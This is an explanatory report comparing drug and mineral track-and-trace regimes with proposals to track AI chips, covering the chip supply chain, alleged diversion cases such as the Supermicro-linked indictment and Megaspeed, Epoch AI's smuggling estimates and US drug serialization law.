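# What Product Track-and-Trace Regimes Teach About Tracking AI Chips

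## What is product tracking, and how do AI chips reach their buyers?

Product tracking, which industry usually calls track and trace, is the practice of recording where goods are (tracking) and who has held them (tracing). The United States and the European Union require it for prescription drugs, mainly to keep fake medicines out of pharmacies. In Central Africa, an industry scheme tags bags of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore so that buyers abroad can show that their purchases did not finance armed groups. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and several proposals would track these chips in a similar way so that governments can detect smuggling and know where large amounts of computing power are located.

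An AI chip is a processor specialized for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the main examples in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the industry. Nvidia, a US company, accounts for about half of the units that the five largest designers have sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, so most of the debate about tracking concerns its products.

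### Basic concepts

"Traceability" has no single international definition. *The Role of Traceability in Critical Mineral Supply Chains*, a report by the International Energy Agency and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, compares the competing definitions and finds that they share a core meaning. A product is traceable if someone can establish with reasonable confidence where it came from, what route it took, who held it and how it physically changed along the way.

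Serialization means giving each unit its own number, as on a banknote. A pot of yogurt instead carries a batch number that it shares with thousands of other pots. The batch number is enough for recalling a bad day's production, but it doesn't help tell an original from a copy, because many pots are supposed to carry it. Serial numbers can help with this, because finding the same one on two banknotes means something is wrong.

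Aggregation is the record of which units are packed inside which larger unit. It lets a warehouse worker log the arrival of forty cases by scanning one label on their pallet instead of scanning each case. But the worker is inferring the contents from the record, and that inference is unreliable if anyone has opened the pallet since it was packed.

A chain of custody is the sequence of a product's holders, together with the records that prove each handover, like the signatures collected for a registered letter. A holder doesn't always own the product, and the IEA and OECD recommend recording firms that process a product without ever owning it. This matters for chips because contract manufacturers and shipping agents hold them for much of their early life.

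Mass balance is a cruder method, in which an inspector checks that the quantity leaving a point does not exceed the quantity that entered it or was produced there. A bakery fails if it buys 100 kilograms of organic flour and sells organic bread that would take 150 kilograms to make. It passes if it mixes organic with ordinary flour but sells no more bread as organic than its organic flour could make, even though nobody can say which loaf holds which flour. For that reason, the IEA and OECD rank mass balance well below methods that preserve each product's identity.

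Tracking regimes exist to catch counterfeiting and diversion. Counterfeiting is misrepresenting a product's identity, maker or origin, for example by forging a handbag's label. Diversion is moving a genuine product to a buyer or place it was not allowed to reach, as when a trader sells duty-free cigarettes in a corner shop. Because the cigarettes are genuine, examining them more closely does little to reveal the diversion.

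### Four questions

People who check a product may want to know any of four things: whether the unit is genuine, who has held it, where it is now, and whether its present holder is allowed to have it. For a car, no single record answers all four. A police officer can check whether the car is genuine by comparing the number stamped on the chassis with the manufacturer's records, and the registry lists its past and present keepers. Neither source shows where the car is now, and the officer has to consult a separate database of driving licenses to find out whether the driver is allowed to drive it.

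Tracing, as the IEA and OECD use the term, covers authenticity and custody fairly well, and location up to the last recorded handover. It does not cover permission, which an official can judge only by checking the tracing records against a separate list of who may hold what and for which use. The IEA and OECD make a related point about minerals, that a buyer can trace a metal perfectly to its mine and still know nothing about the conditions there.

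For AI chips, the main questions are where a chip is and whether it is allowed to be there. A smuggled Nvidia processor is usually genuine, so it would pass the kind of authenticity check a pharmacist performs. This is the first reason to be cautious about applying lessons from drug tracking to chips.

### From design file to data center

An Nvidia H200, a data-center processor of the Hopper generation, begins as a set of files. Nvidia's engineers spend a year or more on a design, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They then give the fabrication plant a detailed description of the chip's physical layout. At this stage, the two companies have a contract but no chip to track.

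The plant belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers, typically 300 millimeters across. Each wafer yields a few dozen dies of this size. A die is the bare rectangle of silicon that does the computing. TSMC records which wafer each die came from and which lot, or batch, each wafer belonged to. Manufacturers often burn an electronic chip ID into the silicon as well.

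US law already places a duty on firms at this point, through *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), regulators presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip if its designer lacks approved or authorized status, and the foundry or packaging firm has to overcome that presumption. The check covers the designer and the type of chip, but not where each finished unit later goes.

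In the next step, packaging, TSMC joins the die to high-bandwidth memory on a common base to make the packaged chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, which is the most expensive component, and ship it to TSMC. Epoch AI also counts the substrate, the board and final assembly among the parts of one accelerator, so what people usually call "a chip" is the work of several suppliers.

Contract manufacturers then mount the package and its power supply on a small circuit board to make a module. For the H200, usually eight modules plug into one larger baseboard. From this stage on, a customer can read the identifiers without opening the machine. Nvidia's *Locating GPU Serial Number* (2023) explains how an administrator can query a server's management system for the baseboard's serial number and production date, along with the serial number of each installed GPU (graphics processing unit,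 the older name that Nvidia's AI chips still carry). The reply is in effect an aggregation record. Other Nvidia documentation lists two separate identifiers for a GPU, the serial number of its board and a software-readable code called a UUID.

A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro adds ordinary processors, networking, storage and a case, gives the whole machine a serial number and keeps a build record. Much of this work happens in Asia, although Nvidia says it is expanding its supply chain into the United States and Latin America.

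Once the machine goes on sale, the records of it are spread across several parties. Nvidia invoices its direct customers, among them server makers, distributors and large cloud companies. A distributor invoices a reseller, and the reseller invoices whoever runs the data center. Shipping agents keep waybills. For goods leaving the United States, the exporter files an electronic declaration listing their type, quantity, value and recipient, but normally not their serial numbers. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia generates no US export declaration, even where US law requires a license for the sale. The data center's operator records the machine in an inventory for warranty and accounting, but has no general duty to show that inventory to anyone.

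Most of a chip's chain of custody is recorded, but the records are split among half a dozen firms, and outsiders see very little of them. In the *Segment Information* note to its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia assigns revenue to countries by the location of its customers' headquarters, and cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may be different. The public can therefore usually trace chips only as far as the first buyer's headquarters. The US government can generally trace them to the recipient on the export declaration or license, but no further unless officials make an end-use check, which is a visit to confirm that the item is where the buyer said it would be.

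Statistics can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. These estimates help in judging the balance between countries, but an investigator cannot use them to locate a particular H200.

### Choosing a unit

This process produces five things that could each be given a serial number: the die, the packaged chip, the module, the server and the rack. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and in recent designs it works as a single machine. The Blackwell system that Nvidia launched in 2024 connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one rack. Each GPU package contains two dies, so the same cabinet can be counted as one rack, 72 packaged GPUs or 144 GPU dies. If a law doesn't define "chip", people could disagree by a factor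 of two about how many GPU chips the rack contains.

The choice also decides what an inspector can check. A server has a label on the outside, and a customs officer can count servers in a warehouse, but the modules can be removed, so an intact case with a valid label may not contain any. The die is the part that matters, and swapping a sticker can't remove its identity, but it is hidden under a heat sink. Modules are a compromise, since software can read their numbers while the machine is running, but not while it is in a crate. A regime can register several levels and link them by aggregation, but it must then update the records whenever a technician replaces a part.

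The number of records also depends on whether a registry lists chips or servers. The large designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, which would make only 2.5 million entries if all of them sat in eight-chip servers and each server were one entry. A modern database could easily hold either number. Keeping the entries accurate is harder, and the work grows with the number of parts that can move independently.

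### US export controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced license requirements for advanced AI chips bound for China, and a year later it tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing framework, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, and in December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy some chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now review applications to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China case by case, where they had previously presumed denial. Among the conditions,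 a US laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before export, though it may test just a sample from the batch, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. A 25% tariff applies if the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

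Meanwhile, Washington changed its export rules for third countries. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. It also covers chips anywhere in the world that will serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, once a data center provides them with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100, the H200's predecessor, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export rules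 by renting computing power abroad, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The license requirement extends to later resales and changes of use, whether or not the present holder took part in the original sale. Legal duties therefore continue well after the records usually stop, and supplying a chip can become unlawful even if the chip has not moved.

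### Drugs, ore and chips compared

AI chips look easier to track than medicines or minerals in most respects. They are few and expensive, so a tracking cost that would be absurd for a box of antibiotics would add little to the price of an H100. Nearly all of them are made by one company, TSMC. Mineral schemes also rely on a bottleneck, the small number of smelters and refiners that handle most of the material, but ore can't be identified after it is processed there, while a chip can still be identified after it leaves TSMC. TSMC is a good place to register every chip, but because it is at the start of the supply chain, registration there does little to show who holds a chip three years later.

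Buyers of diverted chips have less reason than buyers of medicine to help a tracking system work. A patient wants real medicine, and a pharmacist who finds a bad code has every reason to stop the sale. The buyer of a diverted chip wants the sale to go through, and the chip computes just as well without a clean record. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had smuggled computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. If that is roughly right, such buyers are not rare.

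| | Drug packs | Bags of ore | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Billions a year | Far fewer than drug packs; smelters empty and mix the bags | About 20 million shipped by late 2025, by Epoch AI's count |
| Value of one unit | A few dollars to many thousands | Roughly hundreds to thousands of dollars | $34,000 for an H100 at its release |
| Producers | Many manufacturers | Many small mines, few smelters | Five main designers; TSMC makes nearly all the chips |
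| Useful life | Often two or three years to expiry; the patient uses it once | A short trip to the smelter; the metal lasts | Median 3.9 years from release to the last frontier model trained on the design; longer in other work |
| Does the end buyer want the rules obeyed? | Usually yes | Partly: brands want a clean record, and also cheap metal | Not the buyer of a diverted chip |

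## How are AI chips diverted today, and how many?

In nearly all known cases, AI chips leave the legal supply chain through a sale that looks ordinary. A company outside China orders servers from a manufacturer, signs papers naming itself as the user, takes delivery and sends them on to a buyer in China. Only the stated user is false in the first shipment, so a customs officer who opens the crate finds the goods the documents list.

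Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers "are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He also maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the company that diverts a server may be two or three sales away from Nvidia.

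### The Supermicro-linked case

The largest indictment so far concerns servers from Supermicro, a manufacturer that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. A federal court in Manhattan unsealed it in March 2026, and the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the allegations. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who was a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment doesn't name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

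Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the court papers call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the US and shipped to Company-1 through the manufacturer's premises in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them ended up in China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million worth, sent over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

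The manufacturer's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. According to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds. Chang allegedly helped manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and was involved in false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-center space for its purchases.

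The defendants allegedly put replicas in place of the real servers, which had already left. Prosecutors describe thousands of non-working copies, some of which were in a rented warehouse during the manufacturer's August 2025 audit. Some of the same copies reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the copies and their boxes, according to the US Department of Justice. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

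Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial will begin in March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, which remain unproven against both him and Liaw. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has argued that the three men deceived the company as well.

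The servers were diverted despite a lot of existing tracking, which is worrying for anyone designing a tracking system. They had serial numbers, the sales were documented, and both the manufacturer and the government sent inspectors. The custody record was accurate until the servers reached Company-1 and false after that. If the indictment is right, the people who falsified it included a member of the seller's board. A registry that relied on the same companies to report each transfer would have received the same false entries.

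### Vetting, certificates and inspections

US enforcement relies first on sellers to vet their buyers. The buyer usually signs an end-user certificate, a declaration of who will use the goods and where, and the seller's staff look for signs that it is untrue. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged scheme in which this vetting worked.

In October 2023, Tommy Shad English, who claimed to represent a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company. Of these, 600 contained a chip that required a license for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million toward the order. When the seller prepared a compliance review, English asked the seller to add two associates to the email thread. The seller's staff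 noticed that one of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, had a company based in China, and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chip's manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, as did a second attempt in April 2024, when English ordered 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company. Prosecutors charged English, Zheng and a third man, Matthew Kelly, in March 2026. These allegations are also unproven.

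The certificates were of little use because English was apparently willing to sign whatever the seller required. A suspicious employee who had time to read an email thread provided the useful check. The alleged Supermicro scheme used much the same cover story, that a Southeast Asian company was buying for its own use, and succeeded for longer, perhaps because senior people at the seller were helping.

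End-use checks take place after delivery, and Nvidia carries out some of them itself. According to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless counts 2,400 chips from that deal as diverted. Governments in the region also carry out checks. *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (Lim, 2025) describes Malaysian efforts that followed pressure from Washington.

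BIS has few people for this work. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One officer can count the boxes in a warehouse, but can't open thousands of them or know what happens there the following week.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had also secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker can show that a shipment has crossed a border, which no certificate can do, but only if officials chose that shipment beforehand. Nvidia plans to make overseas buyers run location software, which would cover far more machines.

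Public accounts of the two prosecutions give some idea of what exposes a scheme. In the Supermicro-linked case, the compliance team noticed the growth of Company-1's orders, BIS stopped shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, and video captured the relabeling. In the Thai case, the email thread raised suspicion, and investigators later obtained text messages in which the defendants discussed buyers in China. Neither Justice Department account mentions anyone finding a diverted server by looking up its serial number.

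### Counting Megaspeed's GPUs

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, offers a rare chance to apply a mass-balance test to chips. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, founded it in 2023. The company won Nvidia's approval within four days of its founding and became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

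Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records reported in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, leaving roughly 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

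A mass-balance inspector normally looks for too much coming out, but with chips the warning sign is a shortfall, which shows only that the two counts disagree. Some GPUs may have been in storage, in transit, or delivered after Nvidia's count, and Megaspeed may have sold some lawfully. The 86,000 figure is also converted from counts of servers and racks, so it depends on each machine having contained its full set of GPUs.

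Jensen Huang's testimony makes storage a less reassuring explanation for the missing GPUs. He told senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The unopened boxes could hold some of the missing GPUs, replicas, or nothing, and inspectors can't properly count the GPUs without looking inside.

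Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement of December 23, 2025, partly reproduced in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it accused Bloomberg of "misleading information and incorrect insinuations". It said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence of any violations concerning the illicit transfer of chips".

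What the inspectors have said since does not fully support that defense. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix, and that it was working with customs to find out whether their chips had left the country (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). The ministry described its visits as regular monitoring (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). Nvidia backed Megaspeed for a long time, and as late as November 2026 called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked", but by Huang's account it had cut Megaspeed off well over a year earlier.

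BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List in November 2026, so they need a license for any item covered by US export rules and will normally not get one. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). That audit could settle much of the question of whether chips were diverted, depending on who does it and whether they open the boxes.

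Even a perfect count of diverted chips would miss remote use, which also worries US officials. Megaspeed's internal records show large deals to supply computing capacity to Alibaba's Singapore unit, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A GPU in Malaysia that a Chinese customer uses over the internet passes a mass-balance test. Such rentals were generally legal until the November 2026 rule on remote access.

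### Traces in trade and loan records

Trade statistics for a whole country are harder to interpret. Malaysia imported about $6.45 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. Malaysia was also building data centers quickly, so the surge doesn't prove diversion. An analyst running a mass-balance test on the country would need to know how many GPUs were installed there and how many left legally, and smugglers who ship servers in unmarked boxes are unlikely to declare them accurately when exporting them.

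C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as one item in a much larger contract.

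These findings show that the routes exist, but the amounts they document are tiny compared with estimates of total smuggling. $13.4 million would buy about 400 H100s at their release price of $34,000 each. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named explicitly in the records.

In December 2026, journalists found far more by using serial numbers. The New York Times reviewed filings at China's central bank that listed servers as loan collateral, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The filings did not mention Nvidia, but they included serial numbers, which reporters looked up on the websites of the server makers Supermicro and Gigabyte to learn which processors each machine contained. They identified nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with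 ties to Alice Huang or her family. Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwell processors, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Supermicro said it did not do business with these companies.

The discovery is encouraging for proponents of tracking, but it depended on owners having a reason to report serial numbers truthfully. A lender wants to know which machine it can seize, so a borrower who invents a number may lose the loan. Borrowers also had little reason to expect a foreign journalist to compare the filings with a manufacturer's website. If exporters or US officials start searching such filings routinely, smugglers will probably become more careful about what they put in them.

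### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI drew on cases like these to estimate that China had smuggled in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. At the upper end, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

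Epoch AI reached the figure with two Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for every uncertain input, calculate the total, and repeat this many times to produce a range of results. The diversion model estimates the total from the places where chips leave the legal supply chain, and the resale model estimates it from the market for them in China. A smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

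The diversion model starts with a list of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. The smallest case involves a college student with six older chips. The two largest, the Supermicro-linked case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up almost 90% of the total computing power, and neither has been through a trial.

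Epoch AI then lowers the list's total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers got there, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained GPUs. It also discounts the reports as a whole, assuming a median accuracy of 80%. Finally, it adjusts upward for undetected smuggling, with a median assumption that about 25% of diverted computing power has been detected.

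A calculation using middle values shows how the simulation works. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Discounting that to 80% gives about 150,000. If this is a quarter of the true amount, the total is about 600,000, close to the simulation's median of 530,000.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. With the same 150,000, a rate of 10% implies 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while 80% implies fewer than 200,000. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI was influenced by figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and argues that catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals. This argument is a sensible reason to expect a higher rate than for drug smuggling, but it hardly narrows the range. Epoch AI gives the 90% interval as 10% to 80% in one place and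 10% to 60% in another.

The estimate also depends on how many of Megaspeed's 50,000 GPUs went to China. If none did, the rough calculation above falls to about 430,000, and if all did, it rises to about 790,000. A single honest stocktake in Malaysia could therefore change the estimate by hundreds of thousands.

The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal within China, so vendors advertise and journalists can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, because there was less reporting that year.

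Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate. Some sellers had a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI's usual range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but it allows for even larger vendors between April and July 2025. During that period, Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the Financial Times reported over $1 billion in smuggled chips. The model also adds a share for buyers who arrange their own imports and never appear in the open market. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

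Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their draws, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. The result, 660,000, is still closer to the resale model's figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them raises the median. Averaging also makes the final range narrower than either model's own, which would be fully justified only if the two models were independent. Five cases appear in both lists of evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the lists probably cover some of the same chips.

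### How far the estimates agree

Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, used their figure as a starting point for 2025. Epoch AI set its results beside theirs:

| Median (90% range) | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
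| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

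Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 23% higher than CNAS's in number of chips but 47% higher in computing power. Most of the gap in computing power comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% were Hoppers, while CNAS assumes about 67% and includes more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were Blackwells, partly because of evidence from the Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed reports.

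The similar results corroborate each other less than they appear to, because the estimates share methods and sources. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate closely on CNAS's method and took feedback from Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria. All three draw on much of the same reporting about vendors in China. If that reporting overstated or understated how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

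## How do drug serialization laws work?

The servers in the smuggling cases had serial numbers, but export law generally did not require anyone to check them or pass them on when the servers were sold. Prescription medicines in the United States and the European Union also have serial numbers, and the law specifies who must read them and when. In the United States, each seller sends a pack's number to the buyer, and investigators can use these records to trace the pack. In the EU, a pharmacist looks the number up in a database before giving the pack to a patient.

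### The US system

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) became law in November 2013 and took effect in stages over ten years. The last stage, electronic tracing of individual packages, began on November 27, 2023, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed enforcement. Pharmacies whose owners employ 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians are exempt from some of the law's requirements until November 2027, according to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*.

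Tracing relies on a code that the manufacturer prints on every package. The U.S. Code's *Pharmaceutical Distribution Supply Chain* (2014) defines a package as the smallest unit that the manufacturer intends to sell to a pharmacy, such as one bottle of tablets. The printed code contains the National Drug Code, which identifies the drug and the pack size, along with a serial number of up to 20 characters, the lot number and the expiry date. It appears as text and as a square barcode. Sealed cases that hold a single lot have their own codes.

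Firms may trade only with authorized partners. Manufacturers must register with the FDA, while wholesalers and pharmacies need licenses, usually from a state.

At each sale, the seller sends the buyer two electronic documents. The first, the transaction information, lists the product, quantity, date, and both parties' names and addresses. Since 2023 it has also had to include the code of every package in the sale. PDG's *Foundational Blueprint for 2023 Interoperability, Chapter 1* (2026), a guide from an industry group that works with the FDA, divides the transaction information into 13 data elements and sets a format for each so that the buyer's software can read them. In the second, the transaction statement, the seller declares that it is authorized, that it bought the product from an authorized firm, and that it has not knowingly shipped suspect goods or falsified the information. Under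 the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360eee–1*, wholesalers and pharmacies may not accept ownership of a product without these documents.

The law defines a transaction as a change of ownership, which leaves gaps in the record. A company doesn't have to report moving stock between its own warehouses, and a pharmacy doesn't have to report dispensing a pack to a patient. Logistics firms that store drugs without owning them don't appear as parties to a sale.

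The documents are useful only if they match the goods. Wholesalers usually infer what is in a case from its aggregation record instead of opening it. The FDA's *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024) recommends doing this only if the manufacturer's or repackager's original seal is intact. If the seal was broken on arrival, the buyer should treat the contents as suspect. Small mismatches, such as data listing ten bottles for a box that holds nine, are often clerical errors. The buyer should hold the product until it has resolved the error with the seller, which should take no more than ten business days. But if two packages have the same serial number, the FDA wants the buyer to treat them as suspect immediately.

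A firm with doubts about a pack can also send its code to the manufacturer, which has 24 hours to say whether it issued that code. Wholesalers must do this before they resell packs that customers have returned. A pharmacy that suspects a product must check at least three packages or 10% of them, whichever is greater. It doesn't have to check when it fills an ordinary prescription, so a pack can travel from the factory to a patient without anyone checking its code with the manufacturer.

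### How investigators rebuild a pack's path

Until November 2023, sellers also had to pass on a transaction history, a list of all earlier sales going back to the manufacturer. This requirement expired the day package-level tracing began. Each firm now keeps records of its own purchases and sales for six years and must be able to produce them promptly when someone investigates.

No central database holds these records. The FDA considered one but recommended that firms store their data separately or in a few shared databases, partly because the industry wanted to keep control of its data. An investigator therefore has to ask each owner in turn, as PDG's *Interoperable Tracing* (2023) describes.

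Suppose an FDA investigator finds a suspicious bottle in a pharmacy. The pharmacy's records show that it bought the bottle from Wholesaler B. The investigator asks B, whose records show a purchase from Wholesaler A. A's records show a purchase from the manufacturer, which confirms that it sold A a bottle with the same serial number. According to PDG (2025), each reply should include contact details for the other party to the sale so that the investigator can continue the trace.

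Pharmacies have two business days to answer an official request. Manufacturers and wholesalers have 24 hours, which the FDA generally treats as one business day. If all four firms took the full time allowed, this trace would take five business days. That is quick enough for many recalls, but much too slow for a pharmacist with a customer waiting.

The old history was more convenient for buyers because the whole path came with the goods, but a dishonest seller could forge all of it. Today an investigator can compare the buyer's and seller's separate records. If B claims to have bought a bottle that A has no record of selling, at least one of their records is wrong. But a buyer normally sees only the latest sale, so it won't notice a false record two sales back unless someone runs a trace. Two firms that collude can also produce matching false records.

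The law also limits these requests to recalls and investigations of suspect or illegitimate products, so the FDA can't routinely track packs around the country.

### The EU system

The EU Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 requires most prescription drug packs to have a unique code and a tamper-evident seal. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets the technical rules, which have applied in most member states since February 2019. Belgium, Greece and Italy already had their own systems and could wait until February 2025 to apply the rules.

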